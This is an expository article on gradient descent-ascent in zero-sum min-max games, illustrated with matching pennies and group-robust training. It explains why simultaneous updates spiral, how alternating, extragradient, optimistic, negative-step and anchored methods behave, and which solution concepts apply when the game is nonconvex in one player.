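# Gradient descent-ascent in nonconvex-concave zero-sum games: convergence, divergence and errors in later stages

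## Min-max problems and the gradient descent-ascent rule

A two-player zero-sum game is a contest in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A single function f(x, y) describes it. One player, the minimiser, chooses x to make f small; the other, the maximiser, chooses y to make f large. The usual way to write the problem is

min over x, max over y of f(x, y).

John von Neumann proved the first general theorem about such games in 1928, and economists, control engineers and statisticians have used these games since. In machine learning, x and y are often the parameters of models, sometimes millions of numbers each, so nobody can solve the game by hand. The simplest method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), in which the minimiser takes a small step down the slope of f in x, the maximiser takes a small step up the slope of f in y, and they repeat. In *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating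 Updates in Minimax Optimization*, Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) credit GDA to a 1972 work by Dem'yanov and Pevnyi.

With small enough steps, gradient descent on a single smooth function never increases the function's value. GDA has no such guarantee, since each player can undo the other's progress. Whether it converges depends on the shape of f and the step sizes. The main case here is the nonconvex-concave one, where f may have any smooth shape in x but is concave in y, so every local maximum in y is also a global maximum.

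### A coin game and a training problem

In matching pennies each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins; otherwise the second does. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose heads. Grosse (2022), in *Differentiable Games*, writes the game as

f(x, y) = −xy − (1 − x)(1 − y),

which is minus the probability of a match. Rearranged, this is −½ − 2(x − ½)(y − ½). If both players choose heads half the time, f is −½ and neither can improve by changing alone. Such a point is a Nash equilibrium, and −½ is the value of the game.

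The machine-learning example is robust training. A model that does well on average can do badly on a small part of its data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. The classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group of images. Their remedy was a game. Divide the data into m groups, write ℓ₁(x), …, ℓ_m(x) for the model's average loss on each, and let an opponent choose how much each group counts:

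f(x, y) = y₁ℓ₁(x) + … + y_m ℓ_m(x), where the weights y are nonnegative and sum to one.

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the minimiser is in effect lowering its worst-group loss. The function is linear in y, and therefore concave, but its shape in x depends on the network and is almost never convex.

With a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters, this game raised worst-group accuracy on the bird images to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training under the same penalty. Without the penalty, the network fitted every training group almost perfectly, and the game did not improve worst-group accuracy on a second dataset, which consisted of celebrity faces.

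The same construction is now used to train language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group problems by how often the model currently solves them and let an opponent shift weight towards the groups with high loss. Averaged over three model sizes, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 10.6% higher than with uniform weights.

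This design makes f concave in y, but some others do not. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) describes a version, due to Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, in which a second neural network generates the worst-case data. Because f need not be concave in that network's parameters, the paper treats this version under extra structural assumptions.

### The update rules

Let η_x and η_y be the two players' step sizes, and let ∇_x f and ∇_y f be the gradients of f in x and in y. In simultaneous GDA both players use the old point:

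xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η_x ∇_x f(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η_y ∇_y f(xₜ, yₜ)

In alternating GDA the maximiser sees the minimiser's new move:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η_x ∇_x f(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η_y ∇_y f(xₜ₊₁, yₜ)

In matching pennies at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, with both step sizes 0.1, the slope in x is 1 − 2y = −0.4. The first player therefore raises x to 0.64, because the opponent favours heads and the first player wants to match. The simultaneous rule uses the slope in y at the old x, which is 1 − 2x = −0.2, and moves y to 0.68. The alternating rule uses the slope at the new x, which is −0.28, and moves y to 0.672.

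The two answers differ by 0.008. That gap is proportional to η_x times η_y, so steps ten times smaller make it a hundred times smaller, while the moves themselves shrink only tenfold. As the steps go to zero the two rules therefore merge into one continuous motion, the GDA flow:

dx/dt = −∇_x f(x, y), dy/dt = r ∇_y f(x, y),

where r is the ratio η_y/η_x, held fixed as both shrink. The flow is easier to analyse than the discrete rules, but it hides the errors that finite steps add. It need not settle either: as *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) recalls, on f = xy it circles the origin.

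Often y must stay in a bounded set Y, such as the probabilities between 0 and 1. A step can leave the set, and projection brings it back by replacing the new point with the nearest point of Y. If Y is the interval from 0 to 1, y is 0.95 and the step adds 0.1, then projection turns 1.05 into 1. The maximiser's rule becomes

yₜ₊₁ = P_Y(yₜ + η_y ∇_y f(xₜ, yₜ)),

with P_Y for the projection. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, analyse this form, with x unrestricted and Y convex and bounded. The group weights in robust training allow another way to stay in the set. Sagawa and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. Their model then takes its step using the new weights, so their scheme is alternating, with the maximiser first.

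### The shape of f

Results about GDA rest on a handful of properties, which are easiest to see on a function g(t) of one variable.

A function g is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: |g′(s) − g′(t)| ≤ L|s − t|. For g(t) = t², the slope is 2t, so L = 2. For g(t) = t⁴, no single L works on the whole line, because the slope's rate of change, 12t², is unbounded. In a game, the bound applies to the gradient with respect to x and y together.

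A differentiable function is convex if its graph lies on or above each of its tangent lines, as with t², and concave if it lies on or below them, as with −t². A straight line is both. Strong concavity with constant μ > 0 asks for more. The graph must drop below the tangent at least as fast as a parabola does:

g(s) ≤ g(t) + g′(t)(s − t) − (μ/2)(s − t)².

The function −t² satisfies this with μ = 2. The function −t⁴ is concave but not strongly concave, since it is too flat near zero. Robust training as written above is linear in the weights, so it has no positive μ unless a penalty is added. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a multiple of a divergence between the group weights and uniform weights. Lin and colleagues weight each of N data points separately in a regression problem and subtract half the squared distance from uniform weights, which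 gives μ = 1. Such penalties weaken the opponent by reducing its payoff whenever the weights differ from uniform.

The condition number κ = L/μ is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest. For g(t) = −t² − cos t, the second derivative −2 + cos t ranges from −3 to −1, so L = 3, μ = 1 and κ = 3. A large κ slows gradient ascent because the sharp parts of the function limit the step size to about 1/L, and where the curvature is μ, such a step covers only a fraction 1/κ of the distance to the peak. In a nonconvex-concave game, μ refers to curvature in y alone, while L covers both variables.

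The last property is weaker than strong concavity. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that the slope be large wherever the function is far from its optimal value. For a minimisation problem with lowest value g_min it reads

½ g′(t)² ≥ μ (g(t) − g_min).

On t² the left side is 2t², so the condition holds with μ = 2. The function g(t) = t² + 3 sin² t is not convex, since its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2t, equals −4 at t = π/2. Yet *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that g satisfies the PL condition with μ = 1/40. Part of the reason is that its only flat point is t = 0, the true minimum. The slope vanishes only where 2t = −3 sin 2t. For positive t, the right side is at most 3, so 2t would have to be less than π, but then sin 2t is positive and the right side is negative.

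Under the PL condition, every point with zero gradient is a global optimum, although there may be many of them. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt gave the condition its name in 2016. In their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), they concede that they know of no simple general test for it and that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. In a game, the condition on the maximiser's side is ½‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ (max_{y′} f(x, y′) − f(x, y)) for every x and y.

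### The primal function and the order of play

Suppose the maximiser always answers perfectly. Then the minimiser faces a function of x alone, the primal function

Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

In robust training, Φ(x) is the worst-group loss. For f(x, y) = xy − y²/2, the best response is y = x, which gives Φ(x) = x²/2. The slope of Φ is x, which is also the slope of f in x at y = x. Whenever f is strongly concave in y and y is exactly the best response to x, GDA's step in x is a gradient descent step on Φ. Without strong concavity, Φ can have kinks. For example, if f = xy with y between −1 and 1, then Φ(x) = |x|. If y had no bound in that example, Φ would be infinite everywhere except at x = 0.

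Minimising Φ means that the minimiser chooses x first and the maximiser then chooses y. In the opposite order, the maximum over y of the minimum over x, the minimiser chooses second. Each player does at least as well by choosing second, so min-max is always at least as large as max-min. When f is convex in x and concave in y, the minimax theorem makes the two equal under mild conditions. For example, if f(x, y) = xy + x²/2 with both variables between −1 and 1, then Φ(x) = |x| + x²/2, whose minimum is 0. In the other order, the minimiser replies with x = −y, which gives −y²/2, so the maximiser chooses y = 0 and the value is again 0.

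Flipping one sign gives f(x, y) = xy − x²/2, which is no longer convex in x. The primal function is |x| − x²/2, and its minimum is still 0, at x = 0. But a minimiser who moves second chooses the better end of the interval and gets −|y| − ½. The maximiser's best choice is then y = 0, for a value of −½. The two orders of play now give values that differ by ½, although f is still linear in y.

Robust training has the same gap. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and a nonconvex loss in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while the model trained under any fixed weights has a worst-case loss of 1.0. So we can't find the right weights in advance and then train in the ordinary way. The weights have to be chosen after the model, in response to it.

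Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that most machine-learning games have an intended order of this kind. Simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes does not reflect this order, since it updates x and y in the same way except for the sign.

### What "converges" can mean

GDA produces a sequence of points, and a theorem that it "converges" may be about the last iterate, the average of the iterates, or at least one iterate in the sequence.

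Most people take convergence to mean last-iterate convergence, in which the final point of the run approaches a solution and further steps keep it there. In average-iterate convergence, the mean of all the points approaches a solution. If two players of matching pennies circle the equilibrium indefinitely, their average can approach (½, ½) even if they never come near it themselves. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, take the average as their algorithm's output and measure it by the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by each switching to a best response. In matching pennies that gap is |x − ½| + |y − ½|.

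Many learning rules converge on average, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to convert the averages of one rule into the last iterates of another for a large family of games. But averaging is of little use when the problem is nonconvex. For example, −1 and 1 both minimize Φ(x) = (x² − 1)², but their mean, 0, is a local maximum.

Theorems for nonconvex-concave games therefore usually guarantee only that some iterate is ε-stationary, meaning that the gradient of Φ, or of a smoothed version of Φ where it has kinks, has length at most ε. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, measures success by the average of ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² over the run. If that average is at most ε², at least one xₜ must be ε-stationary. Because this averages squared gradients rather than points, the objection about the hill does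 not apply. Lin and colleagues return a point drawn at random from the run, and stress that their guarantee covers only x, so y may still be moving a lot when x is close to stationary.

The difference can be large even in tiny games. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, a relative of GDA, on games with two actions per player and an equilibrium that mixes both. Across all such games, the smallest duality gap seen in T steps shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to a constant, but no common rate exists for the last iterate. A user who stops the run and keeps the final point can therefore do much worse than the best-iterate theorem suggests.

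### Games with several stages

So far f has been a fixed function. In a game with several stages, the payoff of an early move includes a continuation value, which is the payoff expected from the remaining stages under the players' current strategies. Suppose the minimiser first chooses a probability p of going on to a round of matching pennies, and otherwise stops with a guaranteed payoff of −0.55. If the later round has value V, the early objective is pV − 0.55(1 − p), with slope V + 0.55 in p. Under equilibrium play V is −0.5, the slope is 0.05, and gradient descent correctly lowers p. But if the later players are still learning and are at x = 0.8 and y = 0.7, then V is −0.62, the slope is −0.07, and the same rule raises p. The early gradient is exact, but the function being differentiated will change as the later players learn. If their strategies circle the equilibrium, V swings above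 and below −0.5, and the early slope can change sign repeatedly.

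## Why simultaneous updates circle or spiral outwards

The simplest game on which GDA fails is f(x, y) = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. Its only equilibrium is the origin. Matching pennies has the same form. If x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing heads, each minus ½, the payoff is −2xy plus a constant.

The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so the GDA flow with equal speeds is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x. Suppose both variables start positive. The minimiser lowers x, because y is positive, until x is negative. The maximiser then lowers y until y is negative too, and the minimiser starts raising x. The rate of change of x² + y² is 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the players stay at the same distance from the origin and circle it once every 2π units of time.

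### Leaving the circle

Simultaneous GDA with step size η replaces the flow with

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ.

Square both and add. The cross terms −2ηxₜyₜ and +2ηxₜyₜ cancel, which leaves

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the outward spiral with a picture. The flow is always tangent to the circle, so a straight step in that direction ends outside the circle.

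With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 100 steps and about 145 in 1,000. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, covering the same stretch of the flow as those 1,000 steps takes 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by a factor of about 1.65. Shrinking the steps during the run can keep the total growth finite, but the distance still increases at every step.

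Giving the players different step sizes does not help either. A step then multiplies (x, y) by the matrix with rows (1, −η_x) and (η_y, 1), whose eigenvalues solve (λ − 1)² + η_xη_y = 0. They are 1 ± i√(η_xη_y), with length √(1 + η_xη_y), and this length is the long-run growth factor per step. No pair of positive constant step sizes brings it below one. Only the product matters, so making one player ten times faster and the other ten times slower changes nothing. (A faster maximiser does help in many nonconvex games, but there it has a best response to catch up with. Here the best response to any x other than zero is infinite.)

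Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove more generally that GDA fails to converge on every bilinear game xᵀBy with B nonzero if the step sizes are constant, never negative, or always equal for the two players. For f = xy, one step scales areas by the determinant of the update matrix, 1 + η_xη_y. If the step sizes are never negative, this factor is always at least one, so a patch of starting points can't shrink to the origin.

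### Taking turns

In alternating GDA the second line becomes yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁. This small change produces a conserved quantity, x² + y² − ηxy. To check it, use the update for y and then the update for x:

yₜ₊₁² − ηxₜ₊₁yₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁yₜ = yₜ² + ηxₜ₊₁yₜ

xₜ₊₁² + ηxₜ₊₁yₜ = xₜ₊₁xₜ = xₜ² − ηxₜyₜ

Adding the two lines gives xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² − ηxₜ₊₁yₜ₊₁ = xₜ² + yₜ² − ηxₜyₜ.

Since |xy| is at most (x² + y²)/2, the conserved quantity always lies between 1 − η/2 and 1 + η/2 times the squared distance from the origin. For η below 2, both factors are positive, so the point can't move arbitrarily far away or reach the origin. With η = 0.1, the distance stays within about 5% of its starting value. At η = 2, the conserved quantity is (x − y)², which doesn't limit movement parallel to the line x = y, and the updates take (1, 0) to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and so on. For a general payoff matrix A, Bailey and colleagues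 give the limit on η as 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A.

Alternating GDA does not spiral inwards because each of its half-steps preserves area. The minimiser's half-step slides every point horizontally by an amount that depends only on y, and the maximiser's does the same vertically, by an amount that depends only on x. In *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent*, Xue and Bailey (2026) identify simultaneous and alternating GDA with two standard methods for simulating physical systems that conserve energy, such as planets in orbit. Simultaneous GDA is the explicit Euler method, which adds energy at every step. Alternating GDA is the symplectic Euler method, which keeps the energy nearly constant and so reproduces the orbit.

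### Why the average can converge when the last point does not

The update for x can be read backwards as yₜ = (xₜ − xₜ₊₁)/η. Summed over T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

(y₀ + … + y_{T−1})/T = (x₀ − x_T)/(ηT).

Under alternating updates the numerator stays bounded, so the average of y tends to zero at rate O(1/T). For example, starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the average of y after 1,000 steps is at most about 0.02, while y still swings between roughly −1 and 1.

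The identity also holds for simultaneous updates, but x_T then grows exponentially. From the same start, the average of y after 1,000 steps is about −0.93. So averaging removes a cycle but doesn't make a diverging run converge. If the players choose probabilities, projection keeps the iterates bounded, and the averages of simultaneous GDA converge at rate O(1/√T) with suitable step sizes.

Alternating GDA also does better than simultaneous GDA when the players choose probabilities. In *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player mixes over finitely many actions and a payoff matrix A gives the result. They prove that, with a constant step size η of at most δ/(2√2 L), where L is a bound on ‖A‖, the average strategies after T steps have a duality gap of at most 15/(2ηT), for every T and every starting point.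 Every matrix game has an equilibrium in which each unused action does strictly worse than the actions played. In such an equilibrium, δ is the smallest number among the probabilities of the played actions and the unused actions' payoff shortfalls divided by L. Their 2025 paper on bilinear games required either an equilibrium that uses every action or a starting point close to an equilibrium.

The difficult part of the proof was handling the boundary. Away from it, a version of the conserved quantity above, centred on the equilibrium, is still conserved. Projection can increase this quantity, but only when it sets to zero an action that had positive probability a step earlier. The quantity decreases whenever the players put probability on actions that the equilibrium leaves unused, or when projection keeps at zero an action that the equilibrium uses. Nan and colleagues show that, for small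 steps, the total increase exceeds the total decrease by at most a constant that does not depend on T. They developed the argument with the language model GPT 5.6 Sol, working from patterns in numerical solutions, and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

At the largest permitted step, the bound is about 21L/(δT), which is weak for a game whose equilibrium uses some action only one time in a thousand. Computing δ also requires knowing an equilibrium. For matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, Nan and colleagues prove a sharper bound of 5/(4ηT) for η up to ½, which guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 250 steps at η = ½. In the same run, with one player starting at (¾, ¼) and the other at (½, ½), the gap of the current strategies never falls below ½.

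### What curvature changes

The outward drift has size η², so an inward pull of size η can overcome it if the steps are small enough. Strong convexity in x and strong concavity in y together provide such a pull.

Write z for the pair (x, y), z* for the equilibrium, and G(z) for the vector (∇_x f, −∇_y f), so that simultaneous GDA is zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηG(zₜ). Strong convexity and strong concavity give, respectively,

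∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x*) ≥ f(x, y) − f(x*, y) + (μ/2)‖x − x*‖²

−∇_y f(x, y)·(y − y*) ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x, y) + (μ/2)‖y − y*‖².

In the sum of the right-hand sides, f(x, y) cancels and f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) remains. This difference is at least (μ/2)‖z − z*‖², because x* is the best reply to y* and y* is the best reply to x*. Hence G(z)·(z − z*) ≥ μ‖z − z*‖². Smoothness gives ‖G(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z*‖. Expanding the square of zₜ − z* − ηG(zₜ) and using both bounds gives

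‖zₜ₊₁ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖zₜ − z*‖².

The factor is below one when η < 2μ/L². It is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − 1/κ², so simultaneous GDA needs about κ² steps to reduce the distance by a constant factor. Gradient descent on a single strongly convex function needs about κ steps, because its step size can be κ times larger.

Adding curvature to the bilinear example gives f(x, y) = μx²/2 + xy − μy²/2. Each simultaneous update with step size η now multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point by exactly (1 − ημ)² + η². For small steps, the curvature brings the first term below 1, while the xy coupling adds the second. With μ = 0.1, the updates converge only if the step size is below 0.198. The best step size, 0.099, reduces the squared distance by about 1% per update, so getting ten times closer takes 463 updates.

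Lee and colleagues show that a better analysis can't remove the square. They separate the condition numbers κ_x and κ_y, which describe each player's own curvature, from κ_xy, the strength of the interaction divided by √(μ_xμ_y). For simultaneous GDA with constant step sizes, they prove matching upper and lower bounds of order (κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²) times a logarithm of the accuracy, so the square comes entirely from the interaction. For alternating GDA, they prove an upper bound of order κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y), again times a logarithm. If all three condition numbers are 100, the bound is 2,200 steps for alternating GDA and 10,200 for simultaneous GDA, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

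Curvature in one variable is often enough to make simultaneous GDA converge. Take f(x, y) = xy + αx²/2 with a small positive α. The squared modulus of the eigenvalues is 1 − ηα + η², so the run converges whenever η < α, even though f is linear in y. The curvature damps x directly, and it also damps y because the motion keeps turning y into x. Wang and Chizat, in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, extend this to many dimensions, where a bilinear flow consists of rotations in separate planes. Curvature damps all of these rotations unless one of the planes has none, and for almost every interaction matrix each plane has some. When interaction dominates, the typical speed of convergence depends on the average curvature rather than the smallest, provided the curvature is spread over enough directions. This result is local, and cycles can survive farther from the equilibrium,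 as they do in some games that satisfy PL conditions.

### Looking ahead

Without curvature, the inward pull has to come from the algorithm. The oldest repair is the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich proposed in 1976. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, then return to the old point and use the new gradient for the real step. On f = xy the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real step is

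xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(yₜ + ηxₜ) = (1 − η²)xₜ − ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(xₜ − ηyₜ) = (1 − η²)yₜ + ηxₜ.

Each variable's current value now has a coefficient of 1 − η² in its update, and the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. In Bailey and colleagues' geometric picture, the step now points into the circle, more like a chord than a tangent. Each step requires two gradient computations.

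Optimistic GDA avoids the second gradient by guessing it. If y has just moved by yₜ − yₜ₋₁, it will probably move by about as much again, so the minimiser uses 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ in place of yₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁), yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

Since yₜ − yₜ₋₁ is about ηxₜ, the correction again subtracts about η²xₜ. This approximation gets worse as the step size η grows. Zhang and Yu (2019) derive exact convergence conditions for these methods in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*. For optimistic GDA on f = xy, the condition reduces to η < 1/√3, or about 0.58.

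Both methods approximate the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step will end: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ₊₁ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁. Going from the new point back to the old one is a simultaneous GDA step with the sign of η reversed, so the proximal point step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η² for any step size. In general, though, each step requires solving a system of equations. Xue and Bailey instead average the gradients at the start and end of the step, which keeps the point exactly on its circle for any step size and makes the time average converge.

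Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous move to the current one. In ordinary minimisation a positive β speeds up convergence, but here it strengthens the rotation. Zhang and Yu prove that on a bilinear game, simultaneous GDA with momentum never converges for any β, and alternating GDA with momentum converges only if β is negative for at least one player. For small steps on f = xy, alternating updates multiply the squared distance by about 1 + 2βη²/(1 − β)³ per step on average, which is below one only if β is negative.

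*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) proves that alternating GDA with β = −½ and η = 1/(5L) converges on every smooth convex-concave game that has an equilibrium. Convergence with negative momentum was previously known only in special cases. The squared gradient norm, averaged over T steps, falls as 1/T. In the strongly convex-strongly concave case, the last iterate reaches accuracy ε in about κ log(1/ε) steps, and no method that uses only gradients can improve on that order.

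### Stepping the wrong way

Shugart and Altschuler's 2025 result leaves the GDA rule as it is and changes only the step sizes. Since the steps can't be constant, symmetric or always nonnegative, their schedule is none of these. On f = xy, the minimiser first takes a normal step of size h while the maximiser takes a step of size −h, which lowers its own payoff. Then they swap. The first step leads to

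x₁ = x₀ − hy₀, y₁ = y₀ − hx₀,

and the second to

x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = (1 − h²)x₀, y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = (1 − h²)y₀.

From (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the players go to (1, −0.1), which is further from the origin, and then to (0.99, 0). The forward and backward moves cancel to first order and leave a small movement straight towards the origin. Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, where a car goes forwards and backwards to move sideways. For a bilinear f, two such steps equal one step of gradient descent on ½‖∇f‖², a function that both players want to reduce.

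Starting at distance 1 with a step size of 0.1, the methods compare as follows on f = xy.

| Method | Factor on the squared distance | Distance after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1.01 per step | 145 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 on average | between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 per step | 0.007 |
| Optimistic GDA | about 0.9899 per step | 0.006 |
| GDA with negative steps | 0.9801 per two steps | 0.007 |

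The version with equal and opposite steps fails on some other convex-concave games. Wherever f has a constant slope, the two steps cancel, and the players alternate between two points forever. For general smooth convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler therefore skip the first player's backward step and toss a coin before each pair of steps to decide which player goes first. With h below 1/(3L), the average squared gradient falls as 1/T. This bound applies to the best iterate or one drawn at random, but they leave open whether it holds for the last iterate. The schedule is better suited to a programmer who controls both players than to two real opponents, who would have little reason to move against their own interest.

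### How fast the last iterate can converge

On f = xy, extragradient shrinks the distance to the solution by a fixed percentage per step, but a large game can contain interactions of very different strengths. Take f = axy, where a can be anything from 0 to L. The gradient's length is a times the distance, so starting from distance 1 with step size η, it is roughly a·exp(−η²a²T/2) after T steps. The gradient shrinks quickly if a is large and is small from the start if a is very small. It is largest in between, at a = 1/(η√T), where its length is still about 0.6/(η√T). So with a constant step size, the guaranteed bound on the gradient's length falls only as T^(−1/2).

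*Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) improves this rate by varying the step size. Most steps are of ordinary size, but an occasional very large one makes progress on the weak interactions. If the trial step and the real step have equal size, the rate comes arbitrarily close to T^(−2/3), and no schedule with equal sizes can do better. If the sizes differ, the rate comes arbitrarily close to T^(−1), the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients. The theorems cover unconstrained games that are linear in each player's variables. It is not known whether such schedules help on other convex-concave games.

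Extragradient can reach the T^(−1) rate exactly, and on all smooth convex-concave games, if it also uses anchoring. An anchored method adds a pull towards the starting point z₀. For plain simultaneous GDA, the anchored rule is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − αₜG(zₜ) + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ).

Pulling the iterates towards an anchor z₀ can stop the outward spiral even when z₀ is not the solution. For f = xy with z₀ = (1, 0) and constant α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the pull scales the old position by 0.99. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance to the limit by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the iterates spiral inwards. They converge to the point where αG(z) = β(z₀ − z), which is about (0.01, 0.1) rather than the origin. The gradient there is β/α times the distance to the anchor, so β/α has to fall over time, while β stays large enough compared with α² to stop the outward spiral.

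Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, settle how fast this can go. An analysis from 2019 had given rates for the squared gradient strictly slower than 1/t, and it was open whether 1/t itself was achievable. They assume that f is convex-concave and has an equilibrium, that there are no constraints, that gradients are exact, and that G changes by at most K times the distance moved. With

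αₜ = 1/(K√(t + γ)), βₜ = γ/(t + γ), γ ≥ 2,

they prove ‖G(zₜ)‖² ≤ C/t for every t ≥ 1, where C depends on K, γ and the start of the run. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof autonomously and wrote it in Lean.

The proof has three steps. The iterates never get further from the equilibrium than √12 times the starting distance. Successive iterates differ by at most a constant over t + γ. Finally, the update rule rearranges to

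G(zₜ) = (zₜ − zₜ₊₁)/αₜ + (βₜ/αₜ)(z₀ − zₜ),

and both terms on the right are of order 1/√t. This is the same order that extragradient achieves with constant steps, for half as many gradient computations per step, but it is well short of the 1/t for ‖G(zₜ)‖ that anchoring and extragradient reach together.

The first two steps need convexity in x. They use the inequality (G(z) − G(w))·(z − w) ≥ 0 for all pairs of points, which implies that, to first order, a small GDA step never moves away from an equilibrium. If f is nonconvex in x, the inequality can fail, and there may be no equilibrium. For example, xy − x²/2 on a bounded interval has none, because the two orders of play give different values.

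## What counts as a solution when one player's problem is nonconvex

In convex-concave games, researchers use GDA and its modified versions to look for a Nash equilibrium. A game that is nonconvex in x may not have one, so theorems about such games need another definition of a solution. Researchers use several, and a point can satisfy one without satisfying another.

### The candidates

A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (x*, y*) with

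f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for all x and y. A local Nash equilibrium has to satisfy this only for x near x* and y near y*. In both definitions each player considers its own moves while the other stands still.

A global minimax point, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, respects the order of play: x* minimises Φ, and y* is a best response to x*. One always exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. The local version is harder to define, because the maximiser's reply has to stay local too. Jin and colleagues call (x*, y*) a local minimax point if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of x* and y*,

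f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x, y′),

where h is some function that goes to zero with δ. In words, y* is a local maximum, and if the minimiser moves slightly, the maximiser has a nearby reply that restores at least the old payoff.

Two weaker targets use only gradients. The first is joint stationarity of f, which holds at a pair (x, y) if neither player can improve to first order. Without constraints, this means that both gradients are zero, so GDA does not move from such a point. The second is stationarity of Φ, which is a condition on x alone. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, call the first "game stationarity" and the second "optimization stationarity".

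The following function separates most of these notions:

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x² − 2(x − y)².

The maximiser gets a lower payoff when y differs from x, so its best response is y = x, and Φ(x) = x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x². The derivative of Φ is x(x + 2)(x − 1), which is zero at −2, 0 and 1.

| Point | Φ | Jointly stationary, and x stationary for Φ | Local minimax | Global minimax | Local Nash | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
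| (−2, −2) | −2.67 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | −0.42 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |

At (1, 1), the second derivative of f in x is −1, so with y fixed at 1 the minimiser can lower f by moving x in either direction. If the maximiser responds optimally, the minimiser no longer gains, since the second derivative of Φ there is 3. At (−2, −2), small moves by the minimiser don't lower f, but a jump to x = 2 with y still at −2 lowers it from −2.67 to −29.3. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, although f is strongly concave in y and Φ has a minimum. The origin is a local maximum of Φ, and a run that starts exactly there never leaves.

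### Points that attract GDA without being equilibria

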